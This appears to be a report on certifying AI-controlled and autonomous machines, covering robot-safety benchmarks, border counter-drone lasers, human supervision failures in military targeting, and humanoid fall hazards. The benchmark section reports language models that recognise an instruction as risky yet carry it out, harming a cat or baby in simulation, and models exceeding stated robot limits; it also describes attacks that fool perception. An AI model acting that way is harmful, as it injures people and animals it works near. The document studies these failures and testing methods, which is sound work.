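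Attackers can exploit the same weaknesses. Researchers have shown that changing an object's appearance can make a detector miss or mislabel it, and that false signals can make a sensor detect something that isn't there. A robot may hit a person it misses, and it will stop for a person it falsely detects, which may be the attacker's goal. Random testing is a poor measure of either risk, because attackers search for the rare inputs on which the network fails.

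### Robots that language models control

Large models that take in images and text can now direct a robot, and they have broad knowledge of what hurts people. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, Google DeepMind's test of this knowledge. The test contains 319 written scenarios based on US hospital injury reports, 287 generated videos and 164 images, each paired with a limit on what the robot may do.

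The leading models of September 2025 identified the most likely injury in 92 percent of the written scenarios. The best score for judging how a proposed action would change the danger was 74 percent. GPT-5's accuracy in recognising risks fell by 40 points on video. Jindal and colleagues also told models about the robot's limits, such as a maximum load, and asked them to point to objects it could handle. Even the best model violated those limits in more than a third of cases.

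The models were also weak on timing. When asked to name the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. A person walks 1.2 metres in that time, as much as the entire separation distance in the factory example. Jindal and colleagues also dropped cases on which their human raters disagreed, which makes scoring cleaner but removes the scenes in which harm is hardest to specify. The models they tested are now old, but this design choice matters for newer tests too.

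Newer models still have trouble acting on what they can recognise. Chang and colleagues gave twelve of them control of a simulated arm and instructions that would cause harm in the scene shown, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. Separately, they asked each model whether carrying out the same instruction would be risky. These are six of the twelve:

| Model | Judges the instruction risky | Refuses because of the danger | Causes harm |
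|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 3% |

Qwen had a low harm rate because it failed at most of the tasks. Across all twelve models, misreading the scene accounted for only 9 percent of the harmful episodes. In 49 percent of the harmful episodes, the model's written comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Harm was most common, at 61 percent, in scenes where the robot created a hazard that looks gentler than an injury, such as putting medicine within a baby's reach or cleaner next to food. Reminding the models that the people and animals were living beings cut the overall harm rate from 37 to 30 percent.

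This is progress compared with SafeAgentBench, a 2024 household test, though the tasks were different. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents in that test rejected only 5 to 10 percent of hazardous instructions. The results also suggest that asking about risk separately before each action would be an easy improvement.

*LEASH* (2026) adds similar checks through three gates that share a safety policy with the model that plans the robot's actions. With these gates, four of six leading models caused no harm on a physical robot across 13 kinds of task. If each task ran ten times, 130 harmless trials would rule out only harm rates above about 2 percent. Any danger left out of the shared policy is also left out of all three gates. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models on real robot arms with four unsafe instructions, and four of the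 models refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object.

These tests mostly measure whether a model declines a bad instruction. In Chang and colleagues' scenes, the hazard is visible from the start and refusing is the only safe response, so they don't test how a robot responds when a bystander walks into its path halfway through a good instruction. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, lists timed faults, moving disturbances and the full reaction time of real robots among what benchmarks leave out. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that the company's robot models are designed to stop work when a person enters their area, but that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", so an integrator would still need the laser scanner.

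### Lasers on the Mexican border

Counter-drone defence involves all of these difficulties because it uses force near other aircraft and above people on the ground. In 2026, US agencies fired high-energy lasers at suspected drones in Texas, with two embarrassing results in February.

The first came near Fort Bliss, beside El Paso. Sources told Funk and Toropin (2026, *Our heads are exploding*) that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had used a laser without coordinating with the FAA. The FAA shut the airspace around the city of nearly 700,000 people for several hours. Funk and Toropin write that the laser hit nothing, but an unnamed official in a Michigan Public (2026) report believed that CBP had shot something down, apparently a party balloon.

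The second incident is better established. On 26 February the military used a laser near Fort Hancock to bring down a drone that lawmakers said belonged to CBP. The FAA, CBP and the Pentagon said in a joint statement that the military had engaged a "seemingly threatening" drone far from populated areas and commercial flights.

The laser evidently worked at Fort Hancock, but the operators misidentified the target. Although "threatening" is no easier to measure than "surrendering", a system can check whether a drone belongs to another US agency if agencies share flight plans or fit their drones with a coded signal. Even a low error rate would matter at the border, where officials counted more than 27,000 drones in the last six months of 2024, or about 150 a day. If one in 50 were friendly and operators mistook one in 100 of those for a threat, they would shoot down a friendly drone about once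 a month.

After demonstrations in March, the FAA (2026) concluded that the laser system does not pose "undue risk to passenger aircraft". The finding covers the harm the FAA is responsible for, which is harm to aircraft, pilots, navigation equipment and air traffic services. It does not cover how often operators pick the wrong target or what happens beneath a falling drone. The lasers then went into regular use. *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they destroyed 11 drones in ten days from late August, and that rain and moisture can weaken the lasers.

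On 9 November five departments signed an agreement on testing and using counter-drone systems. Vincent (2026), in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*, reports that the FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems quickly and may restrict airspace if it wants more protection. The agencies did not publish the text. They say they aim to avoid harming aircraft operations and navigation equipment, and engineers can specify and measure such harm.

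On the day of the announcement, FBI official Devin Kowalski told reporters that even a harmless object dropped from a drone at a large event could start a stampede. Shooting the drone down might also start one. This kind of harm is much harder to specify. An operator deciding whether to shoot down a drone over a stadium would have to compare the danger from the drone with the danger of panic and falling wreckage, and no sensor measures how close a crowd is to panic.

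### Tests that would settle it

Developers could test whether a specification is complete by applying it to past injuries. If outside reviewers checked a representative sample of 300 injuries from similar machines and found that the written harm conditions covered every one, they could say with 95 percent confidence that the conditions miss fewer than 1 percent of such injuries. There are enough accident records to do this for factory arms, but not yet for humanoids in public. For rules such as the one on surrender, testers could show recorded scenes to military lawyers and keep the cases on which they disagree, because developers cannot implement the rule exactly if the lawyers cannot agree on who is surrendering.

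Detection is easier to test. A manufacturer could stage encounters with moving dummies of different sizes, postures and clothing, alone and in groups, and record whether the machine detected each one early enough to stop. Testing 40 situations with 3,000 encounters each, at one a minute, would take 2,000 hours. Detecting every dummy in time would show a miss rate below one in 1,000 in each situation. That is enough to find situations where detection is weak, but far from enough for a fleet that meets a million people a day. The overall miss rate would have to come from logs of real encounters, with a second, independent sensor to detect people the first one missed.

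Agencies at the border could now publish comparable figures on how many tracked objects their operators judged threatening and how many of those turned out to be balloons, birds or the agencies' own drones.

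## Do human supervisors catch the machine's errors?

Many safety rules rely on a person to catch errors when sensors and specifications fall short. Suppose a weapon picks the wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, and the person who approves each engagement stops 90 percent of these errors. One engagement in 10,000 then ends in a wrong attack. If the person stops only 30 percent, seven in 10,000 do, which is not much better than the ten that would occur without human approval.

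An estimate that operators catch 90 percent of the machine's errors assumes that they judge the target independently, but an operator usually sees a label or picture that the machine has selected. Suppose other sources, such as a second sensor or a flight schedule, could reveal only a third of the errors. An operator who stops 90 percent of those and none of the rest stops 30 percent of the total. Perfect attention would raise that to 33 percent, so better information would help far more than a more careful operator.

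Supervisors also refuse correct engagements. If the machine makes ten errors in 10,000 engagements, a supervisor might stop nine of them but also wrongly refuse 1 percent of the correct engagements, or about 100. That may be acceptable when the target is a parked truck, but not when it is a missile about to hit a ship.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the airliner climbing steadily and reaching nearly 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired, but several of the crew reported that it was descending.

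One operator had also linked the airliner to an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. His equipment was still checking the airport after the airliner had left, so it probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground. Once the crew believed they were tracking a fighter, the sailor reporting its altitude seems to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The investigators called this "scenario fulfillment".

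The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds from learning of the possible threat to deciding to fire, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. The officer who passed on the reports of a descent could have checked them on a nearby console but did not. Another officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because of its course and the lack of fighter radar signals.

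The inquiry found that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so the crew had to make that judgment. The data from Aegis were correct, but the crew added an error to them. This contradicts *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the answer. A person who chooses the target, instead of only approving the machine's choice, can cause wrong attacks as well as prevent them.

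The investigators recommended considering identification equipment that automatically follows the tracked aircraft, and an altitude reading on the large screens. They also wanted crews to practise with drones that fly like airliners.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews trusted wrong data and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, of which two hit friendly aircraft.

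The error rate per flight was tiny. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one in 20,000. But the enemy fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so false targets could make up a large share of all targets even though misclassifications were rare, as with the delivery robot's needless stops.

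Patriot can run in two modes, according to MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). In semi-automatic mode the crew responds to the system's prompts, and in automatic mode the system fires without crew input. A crew decided to fire at the Tornado. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", but this means that it had no communications with other units, not that it fired without a person. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had also failed, so the crew had little independent evidence to contradict the label on the screen. Hawley estimates that the crew had under ten seconds to decide, while a press report in the AI Incident Database gives a minute.

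The F/A-18 case involved a misunderstanding about the system's mode. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers ordered the launchers readied to respond to an apparent missile, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry found fault with those procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists the classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and crew training among the contributory factors. Having a human make the decision under those rules did little to protect the Tornado.

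Hawley blames choices made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, and its developers assumed operators would compensate, but nobody tested whether they could. Crews learned routine drills and a culture of "trusting the system without question". The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, and the displays and training to support it. Hawley also wanted more expert crews, but he reports that crews were poorly prepared for a later test of new software, which produced similar errors.

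### Supervisors who are not watching

Supervisors of civilian machines often have nothing to do for hours. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a safety driver to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB found that the driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before impact. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and rarely reviewed the recordings that would have shown drivers looking away.

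Even a willing supervisor needs time to take control. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over from an automated car, with averages in different experiments ranging from 0.7 to about 20 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers about 40 metres in 2.7 seconds. Regaining good control takes longer; in a 2014 simulator study, Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

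Most of these experiments gave the driver a signal to take over. In a case like Herzberg's, the machine doesn't detect its own mistake, so the supervisor has to notice it without a signal. When a child runs into a robot's path 0.4 seconds before a collision, no supervisor can intervene in time.

### What experiments have found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies. It causes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's bad advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

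In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with reliable gauges. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, about 65 percent followed it, even though the gauges showed that it was wrong.

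Rare errors are especially easy to miss. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for objects missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. As a machine improves, its supervisor also gets less practice at spotting its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied.

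#### Identifying military aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had up to ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered advice, and the participant could change the answer. The experimenters had randomly made the advice right or wrong.

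People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Their predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Advice also improved some results. Among participants who had done badly in practice, about half of the relevant switches corrected a mistake for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot.

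Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They examined the easier rounds in which AI advice contradicted the participant's first answer:

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, share of all such rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, share of all such rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
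| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Judging by the last row, cadets would stop about 92 percent of the AI's errors, slightly more than the optimistic supervisor in the opening example. Military training may help, though the cadets also differed from the public in other ways, such as doing much better in practice.

But the design made supervision easier than it would be in combat. The cadets committed to their own answer before seeing the machine's, which protected their independence, and the machine's advice was wrong about half the time. A real operator often sees the machine's answer first and may go weeks without encountering an error. The published figures also imply that the cadets rejected correct advice roughly four times in five when it contradicted their own answer.

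#### When a person and a machine do better together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

In targeting, people have outperformed software at least some of the time. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven, the military's AI targeting system, correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in bad conditions. These numbers are old for such a fast-moving field. If the software now outperforms analysts on ordinary images, a person's contribution will depend more on having information the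 software lacks.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). KEYT reported that Iranian state media put the death toll at 182, including 168 children.

The US had classified the building as part of a naval facility, but it had since become a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but no one saw the note, and the military's systems did not share data.

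Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike on an Iranian school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays that account, though its title goes further. EconoTimes reports Bloomberg's claim that Maven, software made by Palantir, recommended the site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that Maven was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Both claims could be true, because software that accurately retrieves a false record may be working as designed.

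The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision in the strike on a school in Iran. If so, human approval did not prevent the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, so a reviewer who compared them with older images would have had independent evidence missing from the target record.

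Limited time may also have mattered. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts had reviewed the roughly 1,000 targets reported for the first day in Iran, each target would have received about 14 minutes of one person's time. The actual number of reviewers is not public.

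Investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, according to KEYT. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported the demand on 13 July. The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Until the Pentagon releases them, outsiders cannot determine how much the reviewers relied on the software, or whether any of them had both a reason and an opportunity to object.

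### What supervision needs, and how to test it

Supervisors have caught serious errors when they had other information to check the machine against. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of five American missiles to be false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more and ground radar had not confirmed the warning. He had the authority to report a false alarm, and he did so.

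Testers can vary each condition that supervision depends on and measure how many errors people stop:

| Condition | A test before approval |
|---|---|
| Time | Shorten the interval before the machine acts until performance drops |
| Independent information | Insert errors into the machine's data and see whether another source reveals them |
| Workload | Add more machines, targets and radio traffic, including long quiet periods |
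| Training | Use ordinary crews and failures that nobody has told them to expect |
| Authority to refuse | Have a senior officer press for approval of a doubtful target |

A basic test with 20 inserted errors is enough to distinguish a supervisor who stops 90 percent of them (about 18) from one who stops 30 percent (about six). To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is above 90 percent, crews would have to stop 29 out of 29. The inserted errors should resemble the machine's real ones, because an obviously friendly aircraft is much easier to reject as a target than a school that the database lists as a naval base.

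Supervisors are hard to test realistically because the machine's errors must be rare. If it errs once in 1,000 engagements, a test with 29 errors needs 29,000 engagements. Airports have a similar problem, so they insert images of fictional weapons into ordinary baggage scans, which measures how many the screeners miss and gives them practice. An armed force could insert errors into exercises with the weapons disabled, spreading the errors over months and many crews.

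To find out whether supervisors catch a particular machine's errors, testers would run the same scenarios with the machine alone, with people alone and with both together, then count the wrong attacks and missed threats in each. Once the machine was approved for use, the operator would log every recommendation the supervisors refused and have independent reviewers check a sample of those they approved. If reviewers found ten wrong targets among 10,000 recommendations and the supervisors had approved all ten, the supervisors should not count as a safeguard in the safety case. If they had stopped nine, they could count as one for as long as their workload and information stayed the same.

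## Is there always a safe action to fall back on?

When a supervisor or monitor catches an error, the machine still has to do something. Most safety engineering assumes that it has a harmless option, usually stopping. This assumption is nearly true for a factory arm. Aircraft makers spend heavily to provide a safe fallback, and a walking robot or a defensive gun may not have one.

### Four machines compared

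A factory arm is bolted to the floor, and in most designs springs close its brakes and stop it if the power fails. A stopped arm can still pin a hand against a table or drop what it was holding, but engineers can add a way to free the hand and a gripper that holds without power.

If something fails on an aircraft in flight, it has to keep flying on whatever still works until it can land. Regulators normally require twin-engine airliners to stay within an hour's flying time of an airport, measured at the speed they can fly on one engine, but they have approved some types to fly more than five hours away.

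The longer a fallback has to work, the more likely it is to fail. Suppose a robot arm's brakes and an aircraft's remaining engine each fail once in 100,000 hours of use. If the brakes have to work for 0.3 seconds, the chance that they fail in that time is about one in 1.2 billion. If the engine has to work for three hours, the chance is about one in 33,000.

| Machine | Usual fallback action | What must keep working | For how long |
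|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Cut the power and brake | Brakes | Under a second |
| Airliner | Divert and land | An engine, controls and instruments | Up to several hours |
| Walking robot | Sit or lie down | Sensors, balance software and motors | A few seconds |
| Defensive gun | Hold fire | Some other protection for the people it defends | Until the attack ends |

### How a walking robot stays up

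A table stays up without power because its centre of mass is above the area between its legs. A two-legged robot has a much smaller area under its feet, and that area moves with each step. The robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its lean, which engineers call active balance.

A simple model treats the robot as a weight at height h on a stiff leg. If the weight is a small distance x to one side of the foot, gravity accelerates it further that way:

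acceleration of x = (g / h) × x

When a robot with its centre of mass one metre above the floor starts to fall, its lean soon doubles about every 0.22 seconds. It hits the floor in about 1.3 seconds if it starts from a 5-centimetre lean.

The model also gives the place where a moving robot must put its foot to come to rest:

distance ahead of the centre of mass = speed × √(h / g)

At 1 metre per second, that is 32 centimetres. A robot that loses power in mid-stride never takes that step, so it falls.

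### Why an emergency stop can injure

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) presents the findings of a study group at the IEEE, an international engineering association. A fixed robot arm can conventionally be made safe by braking every joint and switching off the power, but Prather and Keller warn that engineers must generally assume a humanoid is unstable in a locked pose. It can topple if its joints are locked, or collapse if they are loose.

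A 70 kg body whose centre of mass drops one metre releases

70 × 9.81 × 1 ≈ 690 joules

The contact model for factory robots allows about 1.6 joules for a brief blow to the chest (280² / (2 × 25,000)). If a robot fell, most of the energy would go into the floor and the robot, but even 1 percent of the total would be more than four times that allowance.

The average humanoid in the study group's data is 163 cm tall and weighs 66 kg. If it topples like a uniform rod, its head is moving at about 4.3 m/s and has an effective mass of 22 kg when it falls to the head height of a child one metre tall. The robot may then trap the child underneath.

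A robot that has to balance can sit down before its power goes off, but its balance software then has to work throughout the stop, so that software becomes part of the safety system. A monitor's backup controller would also have to balance the robot, so it may be nearly as hard to verify as the controller it replaces.

### The proposed remedies

In **controlled sitting**, the motors lower the robot to the floor. If a 70 kg robot reaches the floor at 0.5 metres per second, only about 9 of the original 690 joules are left. This is possible if the motors, sensors and power supply still work and the robot is not already falling too fast.

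Prather and Keller give the example of an exclusion zone that extends as far in every direction as the robot is tall, adjusted for its movement. For the average humanoid, that is 1.63 metres. Someone walking towards the robot covers another 1.6 metres during a one-second fall, so it would need about 3.2 metres of clear floor, which it will rarely have in a shop.

The robot can hold a pose from which it would fall in a chosen direction, away from people. That helps when it is beside one worker, but in a crowd there may be no empty direction to fall in.

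If a designer shrinks every dimension of a robot by 20 percent and keeps the same materials, its mass falls by about half and the energy of a fall by 59 percent, but the robot can then lift less.

Prather and Keller also list soft contact points, low centres of gravity, air bags and overhead gantries. A gantry is probably the most reliable of these, though it confines the robot to the space below it. A heavy wheeled base that stands without power avoids much of the problem but cannot climb stairs.

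### Humanoids that lost control near people

A humanoid robot lurched towards spectators behind a barrier at a festival in China in February 2025, and staff pulled it back. Reuters reported that at a robot half-marathon in Beijing that April, one robot hit a railing a few metres into its run and its operator fell over.

In mid-2025 Cix Liv, who runs a robot-fighting company called REK, posted a video of a humanoid robot thrashing its limbs while hanging from a support. Liv said the team had run the robot's full-body control software while its feet were off the ground. Software designed for a robot standing on a floor can make it move violently when it is suspended, so a gantry that lifts a robot off its feet also needs to switch off the balance software.

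These cases show that humanoids lose control within reach of people, but not how often. People share videos of the worst moments, and manufacturers do not routinely publish falls per hour of walking. Better balance would not have prevented the 2026 injury in Xinjiang, where a humanoid kicked a child while making a deliberate movement.

### ISO 25785-1 and the IEEE findings

BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* explains that engineers proposed a new standard because no existing standard for factory arms, personal care robots or driverless trucks covers a balancing robot that moves around an industrial site.

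The new standard, ISO 25785-1, would fill that gap for workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* listed it in mid-2026 as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means consultation had begun. No later stage appears to have become public by early December. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, from Novanta, a company in the working group, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a planned European version.

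The draft excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely, and all robots in non-industrial settings. It therefore excludes a remote-controlled humanoid performing in a shopping centre on both grounds. A separate Part 2 will cover how companies install these robots for particular jobs.

The IEEE group found a deeper problem with counting dangerous failures per hour. A robot can fall even when every part is working, because somebody bumped into it or the floor was wet. Prather and Keller therefore recommend measuring how often a robot succeeds at defined tasks, such as recovering from a push or walking with a load. When they wrote, no published standard test measured this for humanoids, and they concede there are more combinations of task, floor and disturbance than anyone could test.

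### China's 2026 standards

China's market regulator approved the country's first six national standards for humanoids in 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) identifies one as GB/T 48317.2, which covers perception of the surroundings. "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory.

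Beijing Daily's *From "Each in Its Own Terms" to "Comparable on One Scale"* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters, gives some of the figures. A robot should be able to walk steadily on flat ground at 1 metre per second or more, and to update its estimate of its own posture at least 200 times a second. The suggested top speed near people is 0.5 metres per second.

Limiting the robot to that speed, which the newspaper calls a safety red line, does little to reduce the energy of a fall. A 70 kg robot walking at 0.5 metres per second has about 9 joules of energy from its movement, compared with 690 joules from its height. The limit mainly gives people more time to move away and shortens the step the robot must take before it can stop.

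On 2 December, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (2026) invited comments until 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on humanoids' electrical safety. *China plans a standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that the plans also cover mechanical safety and ethics. The ethics standard would require a robot to get the user's confirmation before intimate physical contact. The mechanical safety standard is the natural place for rules on falling, but it is still only a plan.

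Two days earlier, China's science ministry issued ethics guidelines for robot developers. They require that people be able to suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operation when necessary, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). For a walking robot, someone still has to specify what "terminate" means, because cutting the power could make the robot fall on the person who pressed the stop button.

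### When holding fire is also dangerous

For a defensive gun, holding fire prevents one error and may commit another. Let p be the probability that an approaching object is a real threat. Let M be the expected deaths if the gun wrongly holds fire, W the deaths aboard the object if it wrongly shoots, and f the expected deaths from falling fragments, which occur either way. Assuming the shot would stop the attack, firing costs fewer lives on average if

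p × M > (1 − p) × W + f

which rearranges to

p > (W + f) / (W + M)

The numbers of deaths here are illustrative:

| Where the gun is, and what else the object might be | W | f | M | Fire if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote desert post, hobby drone | 0 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Barracks beside a town, hobby drone | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 5% |
| The same barracks, two-seat aircraft | 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 53% |
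| Warship near an air route, airliner | 290 | 0 | 30 | 91% |
| Full stadium, where even a hostile drone could do little | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Never |

If a missed attack on the barracks would kill six people instead of two, the threshold for the possible light aircraft falls from 53 to 26 percent. If the missed attack would still kill two but the commander counts each bystander's death as twice as bad as a soldier's, the threshold rises from 53 to 70 percent. Engineers can estimate how many people each error would kill, but they have no special authority to decide how much each death should count.

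The value of p also depends on how common threats are. Suppose a sensor flags 99 percent of hostile objects and 1 percent of harmless ones. If one object in 1,000 is hostile, a flagged object has only a 9 percent chance of being a threat. At that probability, the gun at the barracks should fire if the object would otherwise be a hobby drone, but not if it would otherwise be a light aircraft. In a battle where half of all objects are hostile, a flagged object has a 99 percent chance of being a threat, and firing is right in every row except the stadium.

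An army can make holding fire safer by protecting people in other ways. If shelters cut the expected deaths at the barracks from 2 to 0.2, the threshold for firing at a possible hobby drone rises from 5 to 50 percent, so the gun can hold fire until there is better evidence.

### The "risk of inaction" order

Officials face the same two errors when they decide whether a base may use a counter-drone system at all. In a memo dated 5 November, the defence secretary told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use such systems as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). They must report each one to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates American counter-drone work.

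The memo updated a 28 September order. *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026) lists that order's other measures. Officials must give reasons for a denial. If they do not act within 30 days, the requester notifies the secretary's office. The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

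There is a good argument for recording delays in approval, because a record makes the harm caused by delay visible. An official who approves a laser that hits an airliner will face an inquiry, while one who leaves a base's request unanswered may never hear of it again, even if a drone later kills somebody there. Delay is therefore safer for the official, whether or not it is safer for the soldiers.

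The objection is that the record includes the harm a refusal might allow but not the harm it might prevent. This amounts to setting W and f to zero, which lowers the threshold for firing to zero as well. When the military shot down a border agency's drone in Texas in February, a delay would have saved the drone, but this kind of record would have listed the delay only as a risk.

The objection applies more to the record than to the whole approval process. Safety reviews continue, and the September order allows interim approvals only where testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable. MIL-STD-882E also requires an official to accept the risk of using a system. But those acceptances are kept in separate files. And an official whose refusals are reported to the task force as risks has a reason to refuse less often, even when refusing is right.

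### Which machines existing methods can certify

Existing methods work well where the fallback is simple enough to verify separately from the learned controller. This is the case for fixed arms, slow wheeled robots that stay upright without power, drones over nearly empty land, and aircraft whose conventional backup systems can fly and land them without the learned component.

An authority could approve a humanoid on similar grounds if its surroundings provide the fallback, such as a gantry or a fence that keeps people farther away than the robot can fall. When a full-sized humanoid walks freely among the public, the fallback is its balance controller, and no authority yet has an agreed test for that.

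Testers could start by pushing, tripping and loading a robot 30,000 times, which would take 500 hours at one disturbance a minute. If it never fell, they could be 95 percent confident that it falls in fewer than one in 10,000 such disturbances. But at a rate of one in 10,000, a fleet of 1,000 robots that each met 20 disturbances a day would still have two falls a day. Manufacturers therefore also need to show that a fall does little harm, by dropping robots onto instrumented dummies of adults and children and publishing the forces. If a full-sized robot cannot pass this test, it needs a lighter body or a wheeled base before it works among the public.

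For a defensive gun, testers can measure how often it mistakes harmless objects for threats and how often it misses real ones. A government then has to state how it weighs the two errors, so that a certifier can check whether the gun fires at the right threshold in each place. The task force could help by recording the expected harm from each approval as well as each refusal. After a year, it could count the drone attacks at bases that had to wait for approval and compare them with the wrong targets hit and bystanders injured at bases that did not have to wait.
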